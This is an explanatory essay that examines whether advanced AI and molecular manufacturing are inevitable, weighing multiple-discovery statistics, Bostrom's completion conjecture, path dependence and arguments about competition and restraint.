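# Are Advanced AI and Molecular Nanotechnology Inevitable? Arguments, Timing Forecasts and Their Record

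## What does it mean to call a future technology inevitable?

People described advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and molecular manufacturing in detail long before anyone knew how to build them. Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Molecular manufacturing, also called molecular nanotechnology or atomically precise manufacturing, means building products by using programmable molecular machinery to guide reactive molecules into place. For more than sixty years, scientists, inventors and company founders have said that one or the other will come whatever anyone does, and that only the date is uncertain.

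AI has since become one of the world's largest industries, but nobody has yet built a machine that makes a useful product by molecular manufacturing. Whether "inevitable" was the right word for either technology depends on what people meant by it, and they have meant at least five things.

### The two technologies

Definitions of advanced AI set different standards. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, means a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can do. AI of roughly this kind is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the "versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measure it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) cites both definitions and objects that human cognition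 is not really general and that Hassabis's wording leaves out physical tasks such as moving around. A claim that AGI is inevitable can be no clearer than the definition of AGI behind it. Two people may agree on everything AI will do in the next decade and still disagree about whether AGI will have arrived, if only one of them requires it to perform physical tasks.

Molecular manufacturing is meant to overcome a limit of ordinary chemistry, in which molecules tumble about in a liquid and react wherever they happen to meet. If a large molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, stirring in a reagent will seldom replace one chosen atom and leave the other ninety-nine alone. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed using a machine to hold the large molecule and bring a reagent molecule to the right spot on it. Mechanosynthesis is the making or breaking of bonds by positioning the reacting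 parts in this way. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), by researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, adds that the control must be precise and work in three dimensions.

Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his 1986 book, called the machine an assembler. In his account, biochemists would first learn to design proteins that fold predictably. They would build simple machines from those proteins, then use them to make machines of tougher material. The tougher machines would bond atoms in "virtually any stable pattern", including that of another assembler.

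Drexler soon dropped the free-standing assembler, a microscopic machine that carries everything it needs to copy itself. His 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, analysed desktop-sized systems instead, and he later explained that tiny self-replicating machines were needlessly complex and inefficient. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, made the same point against the popular fear of runaway replicators. The later design is the nanofactory. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes it as a programmable factory, desktop-sized or larger, in which arrays of nanoscale devices take in simple feedstocks and guide the reactive molecules into place according to a data file, much as a 3D printer does. A nanofactory could still make the parts of another nanofactory.

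*Nanosystems* describes a system that would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours), using devices that each perform more than a million operations a second. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, a device performing a million operations a second adds 10¹⁰ atoms in 10,000 seconds, so the system would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working in parallel.

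Experimenters are a long way from this. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, also at CBN Nano Technologies, worked at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero. Their tools were molecules standing upright on a silicon surface, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms under an iodine cap. The team cleared two hydrogen atoms from a chosen site on a second silicon surface and removed the iodine from a tool. They then brought the surfaces together in steps of 50 picometres until the carbon pair bonded to the site and stayed there when they pulled back. Nine transfers made an X-shaped pattern of 18 carbon atoms. Placing a single pair worked in 184 of 197 attempts. In a sequence of four transfers, the later ones stacking carbon on carbon, each step had a success rate between 84% and 97%, giving about a 70% chance that all four would work. The experiment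 demonstrated mechanosynthesis, but with far less reliability and speed than a factory would need.

### Who has called them inevitable

On 29 December 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman told a meeting of the American Physical Society that the ability to see and do things at the atomic level was "a development which I think cannot be avoided". The talk was published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960).

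Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit went further in 1991. In *Unbounding the Future*, they described molecular manufacturing as "almost inevitable". They argued on economic and military grounds that, in a competitive world, somebody will almost surely develop any reasonably cheap technology with enormous uses. The only exception they could picture was the collapse of civilisation. Neil Jacobstein, in a lecture on the Doug Engelbart Institute's website, said that the debate had moved on from "if" to how and when. That was true of the field's enthusiasts, but *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, a RAND Corporation study by Nelson and Shipbaugh (1995), reported that scientists and policymakers were still arguing over whether the technology was viable in the foreseeable future. Twenty years later, GiveWell found no scientific consensus that it was feasible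 even in principle.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the modern claim that AI is inevitable to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge declared a "technological singularity" inevitable, meaning a point past which accelerating technology transforms human life beyond recognition, though he thought nobody could yet predict how it would happen. In 2021 Sam Altman of OpenAI called technological progress "unstoppable". The inventor Ray Kurzweil has been confident about both technologies. He called the singularity humanity's destiny, and he wrote in an endorsement for Drexler's 2006 edition that the roadmap to full molecular manufacturing was now clear.

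*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, October 2025) makes the most sweeping version of the claim. It says that AI able to replace human workers entirely "will inevitably be created", and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". The argument rests largely on competition. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil wrote it on behalf of their company, Mechanize, and it ends with an invitation to apply for a job there.

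Others who expect enormous change from AI have been more careful. Fisher and Severini report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set two conditions for "posthumanity", his term for a radical transformation of humanity by technology. Present technological trends must continue, and superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every cognitive field, must be feasible. Bostrom thought both conditions were likely but neither was guaranteed, so his view is a probabilistic forecast rather than a claim that posthumanity is inevitable.

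### Five claims inside one word

When people call a technology inevitable, they may be claiming any of these:

1. Physics permits it.
2. People could engineer it.
3. Someone will build it eventually.
4. Someone will build it by a given date.
5. No choice made now changes the outcome.

Each claim, down to the one about the date, implies the one above it and needs more evidence. A good argument for one claim gives little support to the next, and both technologies provide cases where one claim is well supported and the next is not.

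A nanofactory might be consistent with the laws of physics even if engineers have no workable way to develop one. Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes him describing it as the study of "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to the consequences of human actions. A committee under the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the results in 2006. According to GiveWell, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in the calculations but concluded that nobody could reliably predict what error rates, speeds or efficiencies nanofactories would attain. The physicist Richard Jones doubts the step from soft machines made of biological molecules to hard ones.

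The human brain is a physical object that thinks, which settles all or most of the question of whether AI is physically possible. But the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn argued, in Fisher and Severini's summary, that the concepts of intelligence and consciousness were too poorly worked out for anyone to construct either from scratch. If they were right, engineers couldn't build a mind even though nature can produce one. Engineers have since made a lot of progress by training systems on data, without an agreed theory of either concept, so the gap between what is physically possible and what engineers can build looks much smaller for AI than for nanofactories.

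People also leave feasible things unbuilt. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit thought a long, deliberate effort could perhaps produce a bacterium-sized machine that eats whatever it finds and copies itself in the wild, but they called the incentive to try "negligible". A factory supplies its machines with parts, so manufacturers would have no more use for a foraging replicator than for a car that refuels itself from tree sap. They did fear that someone might one day build one out of spite if nobody regulated the technology. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two other advocates of molecular manufacturing, make the general point in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*: people will not inevitably use an available technology if they don't clearly see its benefit.

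Engineers might become able to build a machine with exactly the same strengths and weaknesses as people, yet never build one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues for specialised systems that adapt quickly to new tasks. If buyers prefer those systems, engineers may have little reason to build the humanlike machine.

Of the claims on the list, dates fail most often. Drexler wrote that engineers cannot accurately predict when a technology will arrive, and gave the example of the space shuttle, which was clearly possible but arrived years later than forecast. Yet in the same book he predicted that assemblers and related technologies would spread across the world in ten to fifty years. If the first nanofactory were built in 2070, the belief that someone would build one would be correct, but the fifty-year limit would be wrong. Something similar happened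 in computer chess. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a machine would become world champion within ten years, but none beat the reigning human champion in a match until 1997.

Finally, a technology can arrive on schedule and still leave nearly everything people care about undecided. Towards the end of their book, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit sketch the conventional outlook of their day, in which technology hardly changes for fifty years, and then imagine variations in which primitive assemblers arrive. In one, everybody rushes to develop the technology without safeguards until a military research group builds a replicator that consumes the world. In another, the democracies ban the technology, which drives the work into secret state programmes and criminal laboratories. In a third, Japan builds the first machine and keeps the method to itself, and its rivals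 respond with an arms race. The three dismissed the reckless rush as absurd and hoped that the ban would prove absurd too. They plainly held two consistent beliefs, that the technology was coming and that its consequences "will depend on human actions".

The same holds for AI. Even if someone builds AI by 2035 that can do every job, choices made before then could still settle which country or company controls it. Barnett and colleagues accept that bans and barriers can cause delay, and they say that people can choose between building the technology themselves and waiting for others to do it. They treat as fixed only that the technology will eventually be built, so their claim about choice doesn't commit them to a date. When someone says "no choice changes the outcome", the outcome could be whether the technology ever exists, when it arrives, who controls it, or what it does to people, so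 readers need to ask which is meant.

### A capability and its forms

A claim about a general capability can easily turn into a claim about one machine, as happened with Feynman's 1959 remark. He was speaking of seeing and working at the atomic scale, by whatever means. He did sketch a method in which machines build successively smaller machines, but he joked that by the time it worked, chemists would have learned to synthesise anything and made it useless. Drexler quoted the remark in 1986 as if it applied to the assembler. Feynman's claim about the capability has held up well, and IBM researchers later spelled out their company's name in single atoms. The claim about the assembler has not, and Drexler himself replaced the design.

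Drexler recognized that we can predict a capability without predicting the design that will achieve it. He gave the example of making DNA to order. Feynman's machines could presumably have done this, but biochemists did it without them, using specific chemical tricks that nobody could have foreseen in 1959. Drexler concluded that in a race towards the limits of physics, the finish line is predictable even though the runners' path and pace are not.

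Barnett and colleagues allow for the same variation in detail in history, noting that separate civilisations all developed writing but put it on clay, papyrus or bamboo, depending on local supplies. They are stricter about AI, predicting autonomous agents that replace workers and rejecting the idea that society could settle for tools that assist workers. This prediction is about how AI will be designed and used, so it could be wrong even if AI came to exceed people at everything.

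### Technological determinism

The strongest of these statements reflect an older doctrine, technological determinism. This is the view that technology develops along a course largely independent of what people choose, and shapes society accordingly. Barnett and colleagues come close to a pure form of it when they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley.

Many historians and sociologists of technology dispute the doctrine, pointing to cases in which more than one design would have worked and the interests of particular groups helped decide which was adopted. The historian David Noble, for instance, argued that American industry chose numerical control to automate its machine tools over a workable method that recorded a machinist's movements, partly because managers wanted control of the shop floor. Fisher and Severini make a related criticism of Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft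 AI when they wrote, whose book *The Coming Wave* treats the spread of AI as inevitable. They think Suleyman avoids claiming that the universe has a purpose only by treating "technology" as a single being with its own fate. They add that believing a transformative technology is coming gives people a reason to get there first, which helps bring it about.

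## Do inventions arrive once the conditions for them exist?

The main historical argument for inevitability starts from the fact that different people often invent the same thing independently. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat (a notice of an invention in progress) for an almost identical design. Barnett and colleagues cite this case and a clearer example of independent invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out the process smelters still use to make aluminium, which is to dissolve aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and pass a current through it. Neither knew of the other's work.

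Sociologists use the term multiple discovery when several people independently make the same discovery or invention. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, from logarithms to the sewing machine, in their article "Are Inventions Inevitable?" Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes one of their examples: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" If five people are close to an invention, the death of any one of them makes little difference to whether it gets invented.

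The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, discoveries made only once need explaining, and the explanation is often that the other searchers heard the news and stopped. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

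People who retell the argument tend to drop the condition about attention, but the history of anaesthesia shows why it matters. Ogburn and Thomas list five people who used ether as an anaesthetic between 1842 and 1846. Chemists had known how to make ether since the sixteenth century, but several people began trying it on patients only in the 1840s. When several people invent the same thing at about the same time, it may therefore have been possible long before.

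### How often it happens

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects attempts to measure the rate of independent discovery, which a list of cases cannot show. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the chance of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit their protein models in a shared databank before publication, found that teams had independently worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases. The rate looks far lower for US patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first. Even if every one was a true case of simultaneous invention, they amount to about 0.02% of patents.

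In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter examined about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. In 72 of them (38%), two or more people succeeded or nearly succeeded, apparently independently. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel, for example. In another 33, somebody else had made a serious attempt or described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Potter tried to exclude copying, such as the vulcanised rubber Thomas Hancock developed after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

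Potter suspects that importance explains part of the gap, and Clancy finds a good deal of evidence that important discoveries are more likely to be made by more than one person or team. More people work on a problem when they can see that it matters. In structural biology, many more teams worked on the proteins whose structures seemed most likely to earn citations than on the rest.

Clancy also uses the rates to calculate how likely a discovery is to remain unmade if its first discoverer drops it. If the chance that somebody else makes it is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody else has made it after twenty years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, it falls to 12%. Oleg Losev made a working light-emitting diode in the Soviet Union in 1927, but American companies did not reinvent them until 1962.

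Multiple discovery is good evidence that if many able people want an invention and are looking for it, someone will eventually make it. Many able people have wanted AI and worked on it for years. Molecular manufacturing has had enthusiasts who thought it enormously important, but far fewer laboratories have tried to build it than have worked on AI.

### Apples on a tree

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price found a different way to read the lists of multiples. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach up and take hold of one at random. Some apples get several hands and some get none. If the average number of hands per apple is *m*, the share of apples with exactly *k* hands is close to the Poisson formula

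*P*(*k*) = *m*ᵏ *e*⁻ᵐ / *k*!

Here *m* is 1, so the share of apples that nobody touches is *e*⁻¹, or about 36.8%. Price set the results beside Merton's collection of 261 multiples:

| Number of discoverers | Apples, out of 1,000 | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 8 |

The model fits closely for up to four discoverers. In it, 264 apples are multiples, and 632 of the 1,000 searchers choose the same apple as someone else. Another 368 apples are never picked, but a historian who interviewed the searchers would hear about rivals constantly and might well conclude that every apple was bound to be picked.

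From the late 1970s onwards, the psychologist Dean Simonton fitted the same distribution to larger collections and used it to argue against the idea that the spirit of the age makes each discovery nearly certain. Suppose there were five searchers per apple on average, which would leave only about seven apples in 1,000 unpicked. Discoveries with five discoverers would then be about twice as common as discoveries with two. In Merton's collection, discoveries with two discoverers are roughly thirty times as common as those with five. This ratio suggests many attempts, each with a modest chance of success, rather than a discovery that nearly everyone was about to make.

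Potter's inventions give a similar result. For 38% of the picked apples to be multiples, the model must have about 0.89 searchers per apple, which leaves 41% of the apples unpicked. This shows only that many inventions can remain unmade even when the rate of multiples is high. It doesn't estimate how many inventions the nineteenth century missed, because the true number of searchers per invention was probably higher. Historians overlook failed rivals, and people stop searching for something once they hear it exists.

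The assumption that all apples are equally attractive is plainly false. One sign is the excess of cases with six or more discoverers in Merton's collection. Without this assumption, the lists are even weaker evidence. If 900 of the searchers choose among half of the apples and 100 choose among the other half, the number of multiples rises slightly, from 264 to about 277, while the number of unpicked apples rises from 368 to about 492.

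A natural reply is that the search doesn't stop after one round. If 1,000 new people go to the tree, still choosing blindly among all the original positions, about 135 apples remain. After a third round there are 50, and after a seventh about one. Real searchers can see which apples have gone, so they should do better.

The reply is right, but only if enough people keep searching and every apple is within somebody's reach. Suppose the number of searchers starts at 1,000 and halves each round. They make only 2,000 attempts in total, and about 135 apples are never picked, even though the search continues until no searchers are left.

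### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the most careful statement of the view that a long enough search finds everything. His Technological Completion Conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

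Bostrom calls a technology possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture concerns capabilities, so it could hold for making atomically precise products even if nobody ever built a nanofactory. A neglected line of research need not undermine the conjecture either, because Bostrom expects that people will reach the capability by some indirect route, or that general progress in instruments and understanding will make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

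He names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or a capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though other work in science and engineering continues.

A third possibility is that the conjecture is true but the prediction is wrong, because the condition that research continues is not met. Human extinction would end all development, and a permanent collapse of civilisation could do the same. Cases like the dwindling crowd around the apple tree, in which research shrinks but never quite stops, are harder to classify. If research has "effectively" ceased whenever the remaining effort is too small to finish the job, the conjecture is close to true by definition. If such research still counts as continuing, the conjecture can fail simply because too few people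 are left working. Bostrom says that the conjecture is not a tautology, and his two ways for it to be false support him, but it still needs an independent standard for how much effort counts as continuing.

The conjecture includes no rate of progress, measure of difficulty or deadline, so a first nanofactory would satisfy it whether it was built in 2050 or 12050, and no amount of waiting could refute it. In a shorter chapter also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom asks people who doubt that some technology will ever arrive whether they mean not in fifty years, two hundred or ten thousand. The question applies equally to believers, because being sure that advanced AI will arrive within ten thousand years gives a government or a company almost nothing to plan with.

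Under Bostrom's conjecture, if physics permits a technology, someone will eventually build it, provided that research continues. This connects two of the five claims inside the word "inevitable", but it doesn't support the claim that no choice changes the outcome. He writes that having a capability doesn't mean using it, that its effects may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, and that history may contain "bifurcation points" where quite different technological systems could have developed.

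### Prerequisites and delays

Barnett and colleagues argue that technologies routinely appear soon after they become possible. They picture technology as a tree of prerequisites that is "discovered, not forged". Nobody could invent the telescope before learning to grind lenses, for example, or electric lighting before learning to generate electricity. One of their examples of this quick arrival is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power for such a model had become available only in about 2020.

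Étienne Fortier-Dubois has been drawing a tree of this kind. In Asterisk, he describes a database of more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, with over 1,700 connections between them. It is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that each connection runs from an earlier technology to a later one and no chain of connections leads back to its start. In one chain, the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the revolving mechanism of Samuel Colt's revolver in 1874 for a camera to photograph Venus crossing the sun. Janssen inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which probably inspired the movie camera that Thomas Edison and William Dickson built in 1891.

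That chain also shows a difficulty for Barnett and colleagues, because it records influence, which doesn't establish necessity. Janssen got the idea from a handgun, but surely someone could have designed a rotating camera without one. To infer that technologies must come in a certain order, we would need to know which connections were necessary, and history shows only the route people took. Fortier-Dubois says that his tree can't be extrapolated to find the next big technology.

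Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that Potter used Anthropic's AI model Claude to assess whether people could have made a wide range of inventions earlier. For most, the answer was no, or not by much. Powered flight needed an engine with a high power-to-weight ratio, which engineers had by about 1880. That puts the earliest feasible aeroplane in the late 1880s, some fifteen years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

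There were exceptions. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards, also came quite late. Fortier-Dubois adds the hourglass. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old and water clocks are much older, but the first evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338, a few decades after Europeans had built fully mechanical clocks.

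How surprising such delays are depends on what counts as a condition. Crawford (2022), in *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, points out that an invention needs a market as well as technical feasibility. This is sensible, but it risks circularity. Whenever an invention seems late, a historian can look for another missing prerequisite, such as a material, a customer or a habit of mind, until no invention counts as late. Marginal Revolution notes that some apparently late ideas were found, on further study, to have lacked a precursor. To test the theory fairly, someone would have to list the conditions before knowing the date of the invention.

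A forecaster has to identify what an invention needs before the invention exists. Barnett and colleagues could pick out computing power as the last missing piece for GPT-4 because the model already existed, but nobody has a complete list of what a nanofactory needs. Even a complete list wouldn't give a date, because the delay after everything needed was in place has been fifteen years in one case and thirteen centuries in another. Late inventions therefore count against any claim that a technology will come by a given date, but not against the claim that it will come eventually, because all of them did come. That is unsurprising, since a list of late inventions can't include those that people could have made but never did.

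### What separate societies had in common

Barnett and colleagues also draw evidence from societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation and terraced fields, cities laid out in grids around central plazas, currency, dyed cotton cloth and the concept of zero. Both also had a monarch, hereditary nobles, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare these similarities to those between the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but have much the same camera-like structure.

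This is strong evidence about farming, cities and writing, since people developed each of them more than once. But there were fewer independent trials than a list of civilisations suggests. Spain got zero from India by way of the Islamic world, and much other Old World technology also spread from place to place. Mexico and Spain are therefore better thought of as samples from two large regions than as two of dozens of separate experiments.

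The comparison also leaves out differences between the two societies. The Aztecs had no smelted iron or gunpowder. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures, but archaeologists have found no sign that anyone there built a cart. The usual explanation is that they had no large animals to pull one, which fits the view that societies respond sensibly to their circumstances. The lack of carts fits less well with the statement that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, since a whole hemisphere went without wheeled transport for thousands of years.

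Clancy describes a study of a shorter experiment of the same kind in modern science. The First World War split researchers into two camps that had little access to each other's journals, and the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. The titles of the two camps' papers also grew less alike with each year of the war. If both camps had been following the same path of discovery, they would be expected to keep making similar discoveries in parallel.

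The Cold War separation of Soviet and American mathematicians lasted much longer. Andrei Kolmogorov and his students at Moscow State University built up areas of mathematics in which Americans did comparatively little. After the Iron Curtain fell, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that mathematicians there had studied such questions extensively. But Clancy sees no clear sign that the end of the separation transformed mathematics as a whole, which may mean that both sides had already found most of what mattered. He suspects that if we could rerun history, the main body of knowledge would develop in much the same way, but the less central parts would differ.

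This supports the claim that someone will eventually obtain a broad and useful capability, but it gives much less reason to expect a particular machine, or to expect inventions to arrive in a particular order.

### Choosing among workable designs

*Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998) reports that historians and sociologists of technology find the idea of inevitability "laughable", and holds that "nothing is historically necessary" in technological change. For example, it says manufacturers could have kept making gas-powered household refrigerators, but electric models won because the power industry influenced what consumers bought.

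The best-known work in this tradition is a 1984 paper by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who named their approach the social construction of technology. They begin by asking which groups had a stake in an artefact and what each group thought it was for. In the 1870s, athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and a bit dangerous, while many women and older riders feared it would throw them on their heads. No design could be best for both groups. The air-filled tyre also changed meaning. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration and laughed at the tyre until riders using it started winning races. After that, the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle with air tyres suited nearly everyone, and the argument about what a bicycle should be died down.

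Economists have reached a similar conclusion through the idea of path dependence, in which early events, some of them accidental, fix which of several workable options people later adopt. W. Brian Arthur showed how this can happen in a 1989 model, which can be explained with illustrative numbers. Suppose technologies A and B compete, and half of all buyers prefer each. A buyer values the preferred technology at 8 and the other at 5, and adds 1 for every earlier buyer of the same technology, because a popular product has more spare parts, software and people who know how to use it. Buyers then choose their favourite until its rival is ahead by four. From that point everyone buys the leader, including those who would have preferred the other, so the lead keeps growing.

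If buyers arrive in random order, the lead changes as it would in a series of coin tosses. It reaches four after an average of sixteen buyers, and A and B are equally likely to win. Someone who knew everything about both products and every buyer's tastes, but not the order of arrival, could only guess the winner. The order would matter just as much if one technology were somewhat better, though the odds would no longer be even.

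Paul David had made the same argument in 1985 about the QWERTY keyboard. Its layout suited early typewriters, whose type bars jammed easily. Typists learned it, offices bought the machines that typists knew, and the layout stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. David believed that QWERTY was an inferior keyboard, but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1990 that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was poor and that August Dvorak himself was involved in producing some of it. Their objection weakens the case that markets get stuck with bad technology, but it doesn't refute Arthur's result that small events can decide between two good ones.

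All of this is evidence that choices can change which design people end up using, but it has little bearing on whether a capability will arrive at all. In Arthur's model, both technologies already exist when the first buyer appears, and Pinch and Bijker's riders were arguing over which bicycle to have. The refrigerators in the column kept food cold on either gas or electricity, so the power companies' influence decided only how people got refrigeration.

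## Does competition make a useful technology impossible to stop?

Multiple discovery suggests that someone will usually make a wanted invention if enough people keep looking for it, but it doesn't show that they will keep looking. People who call a technology inevitable usually argue that competition will keep the search going, because companies and governments can't risk stopping when their rivals won't.

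### How the argument works

A new technology gives its users an advantage in trade or war. Some company or country adopts it, for whatever reason. Even if nobody wants the overall result, rivals must then do the same or lose customers, territory or independence, until the ones that refused no longer matter.

Japan is the usual example. The Tokugawa shoguns tightly controlled firearms for about 250 years, and they were able to because no serious enemy threatened them. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a conscript army with modern rifles.

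In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe used the term "military–economic adaptationism" for the theory that economic and military competition hold societies to a narrow set of paths. He argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, mainly because they look at different scales. People's choices seem to decide everything within one firm or one decade, but over continents and centuries competition weeds out the less successful choices.

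Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* tested part of this argument on about 200 years of data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. Owners of an old technology normally lobby against the new one, and leaders override them when falling behind looks dangerous. Stalin said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or go under.

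This is good evidence that competition matters, though it also means that the pressure rises and falls. The study is about the adoption of technologies that already worked somewhere. Nobody can gain an advantage from a machine that they don't know how to build, so competition has had much less effect on the nanofactory than on AI systems already on sale.

Whether a rival really has to follow depends on the payoffs. Let *g* be what a country gains by being the only one with the technology, and *l* what it loses by being the only one without it. Let *c* be the cost of having it, counting money, accidents and any punishment, minus any benefit that doesn't depend on having an edge. If both countries have the technology, their edges cancel and each bears the cost. For two evenly matched rivals and a positive *c*:

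| Payoffs | What the rivals do |
|---|---|
| *g* and *l* both exceed *c* | Both adopt, and both end up worse off than if neither had |
| *l* exceeds *c*, but *g* doesn't | Each copies the other, so both adopt or both hold back |
| *g* exceeds *c*, but *l* doesn't | One adopts and the other stays out |
| *c* exceeds both | Neither adopts |

If *c* is negative, the technology is worth having for its own sake, and everyone adopts it even without rivalry. The competition argument depends on the payoffs in the first row. When only *l* exceeds *c*, a country will hold back as long as it trusts its rival to do the same, so a reliable way for them to check on each other may be enough to keep the technology out of use. Much of the dispute about restraint is over which payoffs a technology has and whether people can change them.

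### The Mechanize essay and its critics

Barnett and colleagues give the strongest recent version of the argument. They accept that governments have held some technologies back, but say this is easy only when an alternative works nearly as well or the advantages come slowly. If a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, they expect any attempt to prevent its development to fail.

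Their example of a technology with substitutes is nuclear power. A country without reactors can burn coal, oil or gas, or dam its rivers. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants, and both countries have stayed rich. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list kept by a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that some countries have nonetheless lost $1 billion to $10 billion a year in value by forgoing nuclear power, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives.

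Critics answer that people can create substitutes. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, Drago points out that renewable energy couldn't compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors supported it through its unprofitable years.

Holding a technology back can also make it less competitive. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by Rick Korzekwa, nuclear plants got cheaper by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled, until regulation and public opposition began to slow construction in about 1970. If each doubling cut the price by 20%, a plant would cost 33% of the original price after five doublings. If construction stopped after two, a plant would still cost 64%, and opponents could correctly say that nuclear power was too expensive.

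Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test, because no conventional weapon comes close to their power. They note that many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread. But only nine countries have them today, and a tenth, South Africa, dismantled its six bombs around 1990. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, writes in an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog that governments started or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

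Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* examines countries that came within reach of a bomb. Besides Iran, the foreword names four that worried the United States. Pakistan and North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons, while Taiwan and South Korea gave up their programmes under American pressure.

Competition led at least one country to build the bomb, but most of the others that could have built one did not, and they survived. Many of them had American protection, so they lost less by not having their own bomb.

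That protection may not last. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS 2025) argues that the treaty system rewards countries that build nuclear weapons and endangers those that comply, citing Ukraine, Libya, North Korea and Iran. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded. It's unclear whether keeping them would have helped, since Moscow controlled the launch codes. But future restraint depends on what other governments believe, and they may still conclude that giving up nuclear weapons is a mistake.

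The essay's remaining examples of failed restraint are about copying. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, which had a built-in way for the government to read messages. The policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

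In each case the technology already existed, and the authorities were trying to control who could use it. Anyone with an encryption program could make another copy for almost nothing. The examples are weaker evidence about whether people can decline to build a technology when there is no working design to copy. Even copying can take a long time. China kept the secret of silk production from Europe for centuries, although silk was among the most valuable goods in long-distance trade.

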